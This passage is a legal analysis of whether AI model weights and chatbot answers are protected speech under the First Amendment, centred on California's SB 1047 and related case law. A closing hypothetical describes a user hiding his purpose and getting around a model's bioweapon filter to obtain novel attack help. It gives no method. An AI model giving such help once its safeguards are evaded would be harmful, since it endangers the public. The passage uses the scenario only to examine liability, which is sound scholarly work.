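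In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, reversing a trial judge who thought that the code's function overshadowed its expressive side. The judges compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. They said a program's function matters only later, when a court weighs the government's reasons for regulating it under intermediate scrutiny. Because the government had just amended the export rules at issue, the judges sent the case back without deciding whether the rules would pass.

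*Junger* remains binding in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and it is the best precedent for a developer. It applies a demanding version of intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural". During the legislative debate, Chamber of Progress had called the dangers behind SB 1047 "imagined threats". In a court following *Junger*, California would have had to answer that objection with evidence, which in 2024 meant proving the danger of a catastrophe that no model had yet caused. But the court also acknowledged in *Junger* that national security can outweigh the interest in protected speech, so the state would not have had to wait for a catastrophe before regulating.

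### Code that unlocks DVDs

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, considered a defendant who had posted the source code and object code of a program that defeated the encryption on DVDs. Federal copyright law forbids trafficking in such tools. The court distinguished three audiences for code. It said the First Amendment never applies when a programmer uses code to instruct a computer, and sometimes applies when the code communicates with the person using the program. When one programmer uses code to inform another, the court presumed that the First Amendment applies to both source code and object code.

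Applying intermediate scrutiny, the court still upheld the law and an injunction against distributing the code, because Congress was regulating the program's capacity to make a computer decrypt a disc. The court held that this capacity is not speech.

*Corley* weakens the argument that weights cannot be speech if few people can read them. Rozenshtein writes that courts have wisely avoided repeating a trial judge's conclusion in *Bernstein* that object code is protected expression. *Corley* seems to be an exception, since it treated object code the same as source code when programmers exchange it. But a developer who won on this point could still lose the case, because the *Corley* court upheld a ban on publishing code based on what the code did.

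### The 2026 ruling on files for 3D-printed guns

In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute design files or other code that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law bars distribution to anyone in the state except registered or licensed gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes such files, including files for a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. It sued, arguing that all computer code is protected expression.

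The Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, ruled against the company in February 2026, in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. It agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but refused to presume that it does. Whoever claims protection has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Five considerations guide the decision:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
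- how people use it in context;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom;
- the purpose for which it operates;
- what, if anything, it communicates.

The judges rejected *Junger*'s comparison of code to a musical score, reasoning that playing music is always expressive, whereas code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. They found code closer to navigational charts, which courts have treated as technical tools outside the First Amendment even though they are full of information. They also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob one. Rozenshtein had used the same passage two years earlier to argue that weights are not speech.

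Defense Distributed lost because its complaint was inadequate. The court did not find that gun files are never speech. The complaint listed file formats without making clear which files the statute covered or what ideas they conveyed, and the company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add facts. The appeals court therefore did not decide what level of scrutiny applied or rule on the prior restraint claim.

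Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances, because it confirmed that code can qualify as speech. Defense Distributed sees the ruling as a loss for programmers generally. Its lawyer objected to a "file-by-file pleading" of expressiveness in the company's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The company has a point about timing, since a plaintiff now needs technical detail before it can obtain evidence from the other side. That burden would be fairly light for an AI developer, which knows its own model well.

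Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), filed in August, asks the Supreme Court to adopt *Junger*'s approach, under which function matters only after a court decides that the First Amendment applies. The Third Circuit discussed *Junger* at length and declined to follow it, so the conflict between the two decisions is real. The petition also cites *Corley* as support, which is less convincing because *Corley* left some uses of code entirely unprotected. In *CTRLPew LLC v. Chiu*, a federal trial court in Florida adopted the five considerations within about two weeks of the ruling and denied the challenger temporary relief.

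The Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026) shows that New Jersey first waived its right to respond, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court asked for a response. The docket records no decision yet on whether the justices will hear the case. If they do, they could still avoid the question about code and decide only the petition's other question, which is whether the lawsuit belongs in Texas or New Jersey.

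### Whether anyone writes or reads weights

Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) give the fullest reply to the critics of SB 1047 in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which concentrates on the comparison between weights and source code. They argue that weights are almost never anyone's expression, because an automated process sets the numbers during training and no person can read them. By their account, leading experts needed months and a great deal of computing power even to begin unpacking one medium-sized model. They conclude that weights fail both parts of the Supreme Court's test for communicative conduct, which are an intention "to convey a particularized message" and a great likelihood that viewers would understand it.

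They add that SB 1047 would be valid even if a court disagreed with them about weights. The bill restricted release because of what a model could do, and courts have upheld restrictions of that kind on source code, which is far more expressive than weights. Preventing mass casualties is plainly a substantial interest, since the Supreme Court has accepted even preventing petty crime as one. The state also does not have to choose the least restrictive rule. They concede that some versions of the law could fail, for instance if regulators rejected safety certifications without reading them or deliberately set standards that no developer could meet.

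Salib and colleagues wrote in June 2024, before the legislature removed the option of certifying a model as safe. Their argument about function still applies to the final bill, because its release rule also depended on the harm a model could cause.

In his separate article, Rozenshtein focuses more on how people use weights. He argues that code falls on a spectrum between speech and machinery and becomes speech when its expressive role outweighs its functional one. People mainly use weights to run a model. He considers the objection that weights are scientific data, like the output of a seismograph, which is also unreadable in raw form. He answers that a seismograph's output describes something, whereas weights chiefly serve as part of a computer's instructions. He accepts that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, but he expects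 the government to win under the *O'Brien* test.

The argument that weights are not speech because nobody writes each number is weaker than it looks. Photographs are expression even though the photographer does not place each detail. Developers also shape the result, by choosing the data and the training method and then adjusting the model until it behaves as they want. Weights differ from photographs in that nobody publishes the numbers for other people to look at.

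The test for communicative conduct is also open to dispute. The Supreme Court held in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian & Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) that expression need not carry a narrow, articulable message, and it named Jackson Pollock's paintings and the nonsense verse of "Jabberwocky" as clearly protected. A developer could cite *Hurley* to argue that a file of weights needs no particular message to be protected. But paintings and poems are established forms of expression, and the developer would first have to show that a file of weights belongs in the same category.

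The argument from function has a different weakness, because language models mostly produce text. The program in *Corley* decrypted DVDs, and it could do harm without anyone reading anything. But a state that regulates weights because a model can explain how to make a weapon is concerned with words that a person will read and act on. Whether the model's answers are themselves speech is a separate dispute. The comparison with *Corley* is much stronger if the feared harm is a cyberattack that the model carries out on its own.

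### The same weights, published for two purposes

No court has applied the Third Circuit's five considerations to a frontier model in these cases, but it is easy to see how the parties would use them. A developer might publish one set of weights that businesses download to run the model and a university laboratory downloads to find out how the model works.

| Consideration | Download by a business | Download by a laboratory |
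|---|---|---|
| Technical nature | Billions of numbers, no readable text | The same file |
| Use | Load the file and give the model tasks | Probe, compare and alter parts of the model |
| Who communicates with whom | A developer supplies instructions for a computer | Researchers share material with other researchers |
| Purpose | Getting work done | Testing or extending a scientific finding |
| What it communicates | Very little | Possibly how training shaped the model |

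A developer challenging a release rule would fill its complaint with examples of laboratories that study model weights. The state would answthat a developer cannot limit a public download to people who want to study the model. The Third Circuit did not explain how to treat a file that some people study and others only run, because Defense Distributed had not supplied enough facts for the court to reach that question. Under *Junger*, the laboratories' use would probably be enough for the First Amendment to apply, and the court would then decide whether the rule passes intermediate scrutiny.

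Better tools for looking inside models would strengthen the developer's case, though perhaps not by much. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do, has advanced since 2024, and researchers can now trace some of the steps behind particular answers. This weakens the claim that no human can read weights. But Rozenshtein's article had already allowed for "sophisticated computational analysis," and his argument was about why people exchange weights. Taking a model apart to learn how it works resembles another of Kerr's examples, in which one person gives another a new padlock to show how it works. The padlock remains a working lock even though the recipient learns something from it.

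Interpretability could matter more for authorship. If engineers can find the part of a model that governs a certain behavior and change it by hand, then a person has deliberately chosen at least some of the weights. A developer that edited a model to express a point of view would have a better claim to authorship than one that only ran a training program. That claim would cover the edits but probably would not extend to the billions of other weights that nobody chose.

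### Editorial choices and Moody v. NetChoice

Some opponents of AI regulation have concluded that they need a better theory than the one from the encryption cases. One is Dean Ball, whose example of a phishing email Chamber of Progress had used against SB 1047. In a 2026 comment quoted by thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Ball called for moving beyond "'code is speech' copium", meaning wishful thinking. He wanted lawyers to look for facts showing that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression, and he thought the fact that the technology is a large *language* model should matter a great deal.

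The most obvious argument that model weights are speech is that they reflect the developer's editorial judgment. A developer decides which texts a model learns from, which answers to reward, and which subjects the model should avoid. The First Amendment protects a newspaper editor's comparable choices, even when other people wrote the articles.

The Supreme Court gave this theory some support in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on July 1, 2024, a few weeks after the reply from Salib and colleagues appeared. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But a majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. Paradis (2024), in *Regulations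 Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relied on *Moody* to argue for strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about algorithms. She reasoned that if people decide to exclude a certain message and write an algorithm to do it, the algorithm merely carries out their expressive choice. Defense Distributed quotes this passage in its petition. Barrett then asked whether the same is true when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what is hateful. She left the question open, but doubted that a human being had necessarily made an expressive choice in that case. A frontier model is closer to this second example than to the one quoted in the petition.

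Her distinction would divide a developer's work. A company that trains its model not to endorse political candidates has made a choice that the model carries out, but it has made no choice about most of what the model can discuss. Salib and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT describing the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, a subject OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. They argue that an editor chooses what to include, whereas developers build these systems to be able to say nearly anything, including things neither the company nor the user believes.

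*Moody* would therefore be much more useful against a law that restricted which views a model may express. Salib and colleagues agree that a ban on AI systems criticizing the government would be unconstitutional. SB 1047 let developers make a model as conservative, progressive, rude or evasive as they liked, provided that releasing it did not create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. xAI has since claimed in litigation over a Colorado law that a model is expression, but that law regulates different things.

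The editorial judgment argument also fits open weights awkwardly. Anyone who downloads a model can train it further and remove the behavior its developer instilled. The developer still has a claim, just as a newspaper that let every subscriber rewrite its articles would still have edited the first version. But a developer that publishes weights gives up control over the choices that *Moody* protects, so one that cares most about those choices has a reason to keep its model closed.

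### The people who download

First Amendment law also recognizes an interest in receiving speech, but people who download weights have made little use of it so far. *Bernstein* doesn't help them, because the panel said in a footnote that it was addressing Bernstein's right to speak, not the rights of foreign listeners to hear him. In the gun case, the Second Amendment Foundation sued partly because its members wanted to receive the files, but the court didn't consider their interest separately because nobody had shown that the files were speech.

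Rozenshtein thinks that users may have First Amendment rights even if weights are not speech. He compares them to video game players. He argues that a government could not ban the sale of a game on the ground that the First Amendment does not protect its object code, because the ban would keep people from the game itself. But he notes that most people who use AI systems reach them in the cloud or run closed models, and so do not need the weights.

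That answer works for someone who wants to chat with a model, but not for a researcher who wants to examine the model's internal parts or a hospital that refuses to send patient records to another company's servers. The researcher has the better constitutional argument, because the hospital's objection is about privacy and control. Salib and colleagues expect courts to review burdens on listeners and on tools for expression under a deferential test, usually intermediate scrutiny, so a downloader who established a right might still lose a challenge to a well-supported safety rule.

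Downloaders' rights could matter more for models from abroad. In July, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to restrict open-weight models. A foreign company publishing from its own country generally has no First Amendment rights. If the US government barred Americans from downloading Chinese weights, a First Amendment challenge would probably have to rest on Americans' right to receive them.

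### Models offered only as a service

SB 1047's release rule also covered companies that keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. Such a company could hardly claim to be publishing its weights. *Bernstein* and *Junger* would be nearly irrelevant to it, since both concerned people who wanted others to read their code.

Users would have a stronger complaint against a rule that keeps a closed model off the market than against a ban on open weights. Under a ban on open weights, they could still use the model through the developer's servers, but if a closed model is kept off the market, they have no other way to use it. Rozenshtein's comparison with video games fits the closed-model case best. *Corley* also supports the users' complaint, because it allowed that a program may communicate with its user in a way the First Amendment protects. The company would have to base its own claim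 on its editorial choices or on the model's answers.

A closed model is also easier for a state to regulate narrowly. A developer that controls access can block dangerous requests, suspend an account or withdraw the model if testers find a problem, and the state can require those steps without stopping the release. The developer loses all of these options once it publishes the weights. This difference would affect a court's view of whether a complete ban burdens more speech than necessary, even though it has nothing to do with which form of release is more expressive. To defend a ban on releasing a closed model, California would have to explain why safeguards on the service were not enough, while for open weights it could argue that no safeguard would last.

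### Training without publication

Training a model does not publish anything. A company could spend months on a training run, dislike the result and delete the file without anyone outside the company receiving anything. A developer challenging limits on training would have to argue that making something is speech even before anyone communicates it.

The Supreme Court gave some support to a right to train models in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of data on doctors' prescriptions, when it wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech". The Third Circuit discounted that sentence in the gun case because it was not part of the holding. A limited version of the claim is still common sense. If the First Amendment protects a film, a state can't get around that protection by banning the use of cameras. But the First Amendment protects making a film because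 the film is expression, so a right to train would depend on showing that the finished model, or what it produces, is speech.

*Corley* is a more direct obstacle. The Second Circuit held that code a programmer uses to instruct a computer is never speech, and in a training run a program instructs a very large number of chips. Engineers write that program in ordinary source code, and they would have a strong claim to First Amendment protection if they published it. Rozenshtein makes the same distinction when he contrasts weights with the research and human-readable code used to develop them. A right to publish the training program does not imply a right to run it on any amount of hardware, just as a right to publish a chemical formula doesn't settle whether the author may make the chemical.

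The final version of SB 1047 barely raised the question of whether weights are speech, because the legislature had dropped the limit on training. The remaining duty to protect a model against theft did not restrict what a developer could say, and the company most likely to complain about the cost is one that wants to keep its weights secret. The required safety protocol did involve speech, but the objection to it would be that the state compelled a company to write and publish a document.

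Even the May version's duty to refrain from training would have had a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. Salib and colleagues compare a safety rule that forces a developer to shelve a model to a ban on open fires during a drought, which is constitutional even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. The comparison suits training better than release. A fire ban applies regardless of why someone wants to light a fire, and a limit on dangerous training runs would likewise apply whether the developer was building a chatbot or a system for designing proteins.

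## SB 1047 and liability for weapons help: when dangerous information is protected

A chatbot's answers look much more like speech than model weights do, because they are words rather than numbers in a file. SB 1047 made developers responsible for guarding against severe harm that an answer might help someone cause, though it did not ban any particular answer. Some critics objected that this punished a company for its model's answers.

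Courts heard versions of that complaint from a Ku Klux Klan leader, the publisher of a manual for hired killers, and a group that wanted to teach international law to militants, all long before chatbots. The courts let governments punish some dangerous speech, but usually because of what the speaker intended or knew. A developer rarely knows that a user is planning an attack and almost never wants the attack to succeed.

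### What the bill attached to an answer

The enrolled bill limited critical harms to those "caused or materially enabled" by a covered model but did not define "materially enabled". The cyberattack clause covered instructions only if they were "precise". The weapons clause had no such limit, so help that fell short of full instructions might have counted.

To hold a developer liable for an answer that helped an attacker, the attorney general would have had to prove that the developer had violated the bill, most likely by failing to take reasonable care over safeguards or by releasing a model despite an unreasonable risk. In judging reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how rigorously it investigated the risk, and how its precautions compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None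 of these factors concerns the wording of an answer. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, which California law allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

California could therefore have defended the bill as a rule about careless products. Critics would have replied that the safeguards exist to stop a model from saying certain things. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, accepts that premise even though he defends safety laws. He argues that effective laws must limit what AI systems may "say", and that nobody can tell instructions for a toxin from instructions for bubble bath without looking at the content.

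The exclusion for public information weakened the critics' objection. It applied to information already "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" without a covered model. *My takes on SB 1047*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, contains two readings of those words. Under the first, a developer could be liable for repeating public information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. Under the second, the exclusion applies if an ordinary person could have obtained the information, and smaller AI models already make nearly all existing information accessible. The second reading fits the text better, and it would have confined liability mostly to models that contribute something new. But a developer could not have defended itself by showing that a rival's covered model would have given the same answer, because the information had to be accessible without any covered model.

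SB 53, passed a year later, is stricter on this point. According to a California Assembly analysis, its exclusion applies only if the information is available "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of any size).

The exclusion also kept SB 1047 away from the cases a state would be most likely to lose. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer had pieced it together without access to classified documents. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar material. The case suggests that a court may restrict dangerous technical information even if the author means no harm, but also that the restriction becomes pointless once the information is public. Because the order was one trial judge's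 ruling under a federal statute on nuclear secrets, it would have given California little support.

However, the First Amendment protects a scientist's new finding as fully as an old one in a textbook. California would still have needed a legal reason to penalize a company for an answer that was both new and dangerous.

### Incitement

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Klan leader, of advocating violence as a means of political reform. He had warned on camera at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. The Court reversed his conviction.

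A chatbot's weapons help would almost never meet the *Brandenburg* standard. A technical answer doesn't urge anyone to do anything, and an attack that takes months to prepare isn't imminent. Salib adds that when AI systems misbehave, it is generally against their makers' wishes, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a model itself to intend harm. Safety rules also need to cover dangerous answers given during testing, long before anyone is in danger. He thinks such rules could be harder to defend under *Brandenburg* than under strict scrutiny.

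California would have argued that *Brandenburg* was the wrong precedent, because it concerned persuading people to break the law, not showing them how.

### Instruction manuals for crime

That argument succeeded in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). In 1993 James Perry murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The boy's father, who wanted to inherit the boy's injury settlement, had hired Perry. Perry had followed advice in *Hit Man*, a mail-order manual on contract killing. The victims' families sued the publisher, Paladin, and lost before a trial judge who applied *Brandenburg*. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, reversed. It held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher that deliberately helps people commit crimes, even if the crimes are not imminent.

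To get a quick ruling on the constitutional question, Paladin had taken the unusual step of letting the court assume that it intended criminals to use the book to plan murders. The judges thought a jury could have found that intent anyway from the book's contents and marketing. But they suggested that the First Amendment may protect a publisher that merely foresees that some reader will misuse a book. Paladin later settled, so no jury decided what it had intended.

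An AI company would not concede this. It can cite its terms of use, and the fact that it trains its models to refuse weapons questions, as evidence that it did not want to help. *Rice* would be more useful against someone who removed a model's safeguards and advertised the result to criminals. SB 1047 would often not have covered that person, because a small amount of further training did not make anyone a developer under the bill.

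Courts have usually protected publishers that did not intend harm. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which were safe to eat. The Ninth Circuit ruled that product liability law does not cover the ideas in a book and that the publisher had no duty to check their accuracy.

California's supreme court provided a better precedent for the state in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station had offered a cash prize to the first listener to find a traveling disc jockey. During the chase, a teenage driver forced another car off the road and killed the man in it. The court upheld a negligence verdict against the station, though nobody there had wanted a crash, and quickly dismissed its First Amendment defense. But the station had urged its listeners to hurry, while a company that releases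 a general-purpose model doesn't urge anyone to build a weapon.

### Speech that is part of a crime

In their reply to the critics of SB 1047, Salib and colleagues mention a broader exception, for speech integral to criminal conduct. It comes from *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Company* (1949). A union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it stop selling to nonunion peddlers. The company would have broken Missouri's law against restraints of trade by agreeing. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld an order against the picketing because the picketers' speech, though peaceful, was an inseparable part of an illegal scheme. The same reasoning explains why free speech is no defense to a charge of conspiracy.

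To use this exception against a developer, a state would have to connect the developer to a crime. The most obvious crime is the attacker's, but helping a criminal is itself a crime only if the helper has a guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist specific unlawful acts. A company whose model answers millions of strangers does not have a specific unlawful act in mind.

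California could not easily have avoided this problem by making careless release unlawful and then treating the model's answers as part of that offense. That approach would let states create an exception to the First Amendment whenever they created a new offense. In *Chiles*, the conversion-therapy case, the Court required the related conduct to be *separately* unlawful.

### Material support for terrorism

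*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the Supreme Court precedent most helpful to a state, because it allowed the government to punish even speech intended to promote peace. A federal statute makes it a crime to give designated foreign terrorist organizations material support, which includes training and expert advice. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach one of these organizations, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes through international law and to petition the United Nations. The Court ruled 6–3 that the government could forbid this. The Court reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or lend it legitimacy, and it deferred to Congress and the executive branch's assessment of the danger.

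Prosecutors had to show that the speaker knew the group was designated or engaged in terrorism, though not that the speaker wanted to further terrorism. A developer seldom knows who is using its model. The ruling also covers only speech made to a designated group, under its direction, or in coordination with it. And a state legislature can't expect the deference that Congress received on foreign affairs.

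The Court also rejected the government's argument that the *O'Brien* test applied because the statute regulated conduct. It used a more demanding standard because whether the plaintiffs broke the law depended on what they said to the group. A developer could use that passage against California's claim that a rule about weapons help concerns only what a model does.

Salib and colleagues thought the capabilities covered by SB 1047 would "almost certainly" fall into an unprotected category, such as speech integral to crime or material help for foreign terrorists. That seems too confident when the developer knows nothing about the attacker. Salib is more cautious in his own article. He argues at length that AI outputs are not protected speech, partly because he expects that many safety rules would be hard to defend if they were.

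### The federal ban on teaching people to make weapons

A 1999 federal law covers nearly the same subject as SB 1047's weapons clause. It bans teaching or distributing information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence. It also bans giving the information to a particular person while knowing that he or she intends to use it that way. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The Justice Department had advised Congress in 1997 that limits based on intent and knowledge would help such a law survive a First Amendment challenge.

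Intent can be hard to prove even when the speaker has a criminal record. At a public talk in San Diego in 2003, someone asked Rodney Coronado, an environmental activist who had gone to prison for arson, how he had made his firebomb, and he explained. Prosecutors charged him under the 1999 law, but the jury deadlocked in 2007. Coronado then pleaded guilty, so the case did not settle when answering a stranger's question is a crime.

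The law's knowledge provision could apply to an AI company if a user described a planned attack and an employee read the conversation. If no employee read it, prosecutors would have to argue that the company knew what its software had received, and courts have not settled that question.

A developer could violate SB 1047 through carelessness, a much lower standard of fault than the federal law requires. The First Amendment sometimes permits liability on that basis. Salib points out that the Supreme Court requires recklessness for punishing threats but only negligence for defamation of a private person. California could have argued that if a newspaper must pay damages for carelessly harming one person's reputation, a developer can be required to pay for carelessly enabling mass murder. The argument is reasonable, but a court would have to extend the defamation rule to true information, and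 the Supreme Court has been reluctant to create new exceptions to First Amendment protection.

### Whether anyone is speaking

Salib's main argument would remove most of these difficulties. He contends that a model's answer is not protected speech because nobody with First Amendment rights communicates through it. Developers build models that can say almost anything, a point he and his coauthors also made about SB 1047, and users ask questions to get something other than their own thoughts. AI systems themselves have no constitutional rights, and a corporation's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. He compares a developer to a parent, whose child's words are not the parent's expression.

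He allows some exceptions. For instance, a performance artist who spent a month speaking only the words an AI fed into her earpiece would be expressing something. He also accepts that laws on outputs can burden the rights of people who listen to AI systems or use them to write, but he expects courts to review those laws more leniently.

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) accept that a model has no rights and no self to express, but argue that the First Amendment can still protect its output. They compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher that sets policies for its reporters, but admit that it is hard to say whether the company's rights cover answers that nobody there could have predicted. They think the strongest argument is that users have a right to receive information, whoever or whatever produced it. For example, the First Amendment protects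 reading Aristotle, although the dead have no constitutional rights. They also argue that users have a right to speak, and that AI tools deserve the same protection as cameras and the internet.

How a court resolves the disagreement over listeners will depend largely on which of two foreign-speaker cases it follows. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), which Volokh and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda mailed from abroad until the addressee asked for it. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Court let the government refuse a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American professors wanted to hear. Salib reads *Kleindienst* to mean that a legitimate reason is enough to restrict listening to an unprotected speaker. But the decision rested on the federal government's power over immigration, which California lacks, and *Lamont* is the closer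 precedent for a law that keeps words from a willing reader.

Salib would alternatively treat models as tools for speech, which would bring intermediate scrutiny. He relies on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the Court upheld a zoning rule for adult theaters because the city's purpose was to prevent crime nearby, not to suppress films. A weapons rule similarly aims to prevent deaths, not to suppress ideas. But *Boos v. Barry* (1988) weakens the comparison. The Court said there that listeners' reactions to speech are not the kind of side effect it had in mind in *Renton*, and the deaths here would result from an attacker acting on a model's advice.

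Other scholars reach Salib's conclusion for different reasons. According to Lawfare, Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argue that machine output lacks "speech certainty" because no human speaker knows what the output will be at the moment the model produces it. Lawfare also reports that David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models have no communicative intent. According to Columbia Journalism Review, proponents of the speech-certainty rule apply it to all machine-learning systems trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's weights.

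AEI's *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability* takes the more conventional position that outputs amounting to incitement, true threats or obscenity are unprotected, just as they would be from a person, and that most other laws aimed at a chatbot's message face strict scrutiny. Weapons help does not clearly fall into any of those three categories, so its status under this view is uncertain.

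Volokh and colleagues have the better argument on political speech. Their example is a state law that forbids AI systems to criticize the government or discuss abortion, and it would be odd if that law escaped serious review because a machine produced the speech. But it does not follow that users have an equally strong claim to help with making a nerve agent. A court could recognize a general right to receive AI output and still find that the state's interest outweighs that right for a narrow class of answers.

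### Garcia and later rulings

Courts have said little about any of this, and their best-known ruling concerned a chatbot's emotional influence on a child. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had allegedly become attached to a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The companies asked Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds.

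On May 21, 2025, Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She said the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", Courthouse News reported. She thought they had listed other protected media, such as video games, without showing how a chatbot resembled them. But she concluded only that she was not prepared to call the output speech "at this stage", and she might have changed her mind later in the case. She also let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", the Free Speech Center reported.

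Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the passage on words plainly wrong, because stringing words together is speech. He thinks the defense invited the problem by stressing what users had a right to hear and avoiding saying who was publishing the answers. Saying who the publisher was might have hurt the companies in defamation cases, but it would have given them a stronger First Amendment claim here. He also faults Conway for relying on Justice Barrett's nonbinding remarks about AI in *Moody*.

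In a part of the order more relevant to SB 1047, Conway treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, rather than from ideas expressed in it. California would similarly have needed to distinguish a missing safeguard from a dangerous answer. Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. His criticism is stronger for a weapons filter than for an age check, because the filter works by blocking particular content, while an age check controls who may use the service.

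Civil-liberties groups that had not been prominent in the fight over SB 1047 took part in this one. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argued that Conway had defined speech too narrowly and that an appeals court should review the question at once. EFF and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in their own brief that if outputs had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) said the ruling went against "law and logic". The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on these arguments.

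Defamation cases have gone both ways. In May 2025 a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge found, among other things, that Walters had not shown even negligence, which depends on the company's conduct rather than the model's intent. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to dismiss a defamation suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Neither case establishes that a state may penalize a company for a true but dangerous answer.

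The widow of one victim of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A ruling on that argument would bear more directly on liability for weapons help than *Garcia* does.

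In a related case in August 2026, a federal judge refused to block California's law on addictive social media feeds for minors. The judge considered personalized feeds a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech, according to *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026). An AI developer would answer that a feed selects posts other people wrote, while a chatbot composes something new.

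### One answer under the bill and the case law

Suppose a developer's pre-release tests show that people can sometimes trick a new covered model into helping with a biological weapon. The developer adds a filter, learns that its testers can get around it, and releases the model anyway. A year later, a user conceals his purpose, gets past the filter and asks for help with a problem he can't solve. The model produces a solution that nobody has published, and he uses it in an attack that kills many people.

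SB 1047 would very probably have applied. The attack is a critical harm, the model's solution materially enabled it, and the exclusion for public information doesn't apply because the solution was new. The attorney general would then have to prove that the release was careless, and the failed filter tests would be strong evidence of carelessness.

Suppose instead that the attacker had announced his plan, and that an employee had read the conversation and left the account open. The bill would treat the two situations much the same, but several of the speech rules would not.

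| Rule | The attacker hides his purpose | An employee learns of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Incitement (*Brandenburg*) | Not met: the model urges nothing | Still not met |
| Deliberate help with crime (*Rice*) | Not met: the company didn't intend to help | Possible, if a jury infers intent from the decision to leave the account open |
| Speech integral to crime (*Giboney*) | Unlikely: the company isn't part of his crime | Stronger, if the company's help amounts to aiding and abetting |
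| Material support (*Humanitarian Law Project*) | Not met | Met only if the company knows he acts for a terrorist group |
| Federal weapons-teaching law | Not met: neither intent nor knowledge | Probably met if the model keeps helping after the employee learns of the plan |

If the attacker hides his purpose, California can't rely on any of these exceptions. It would have to persuade the court that the answer is not protected speech, that the bill regulates a product and burdens speech only incidentally, or that the bill survives strict scrutiny.

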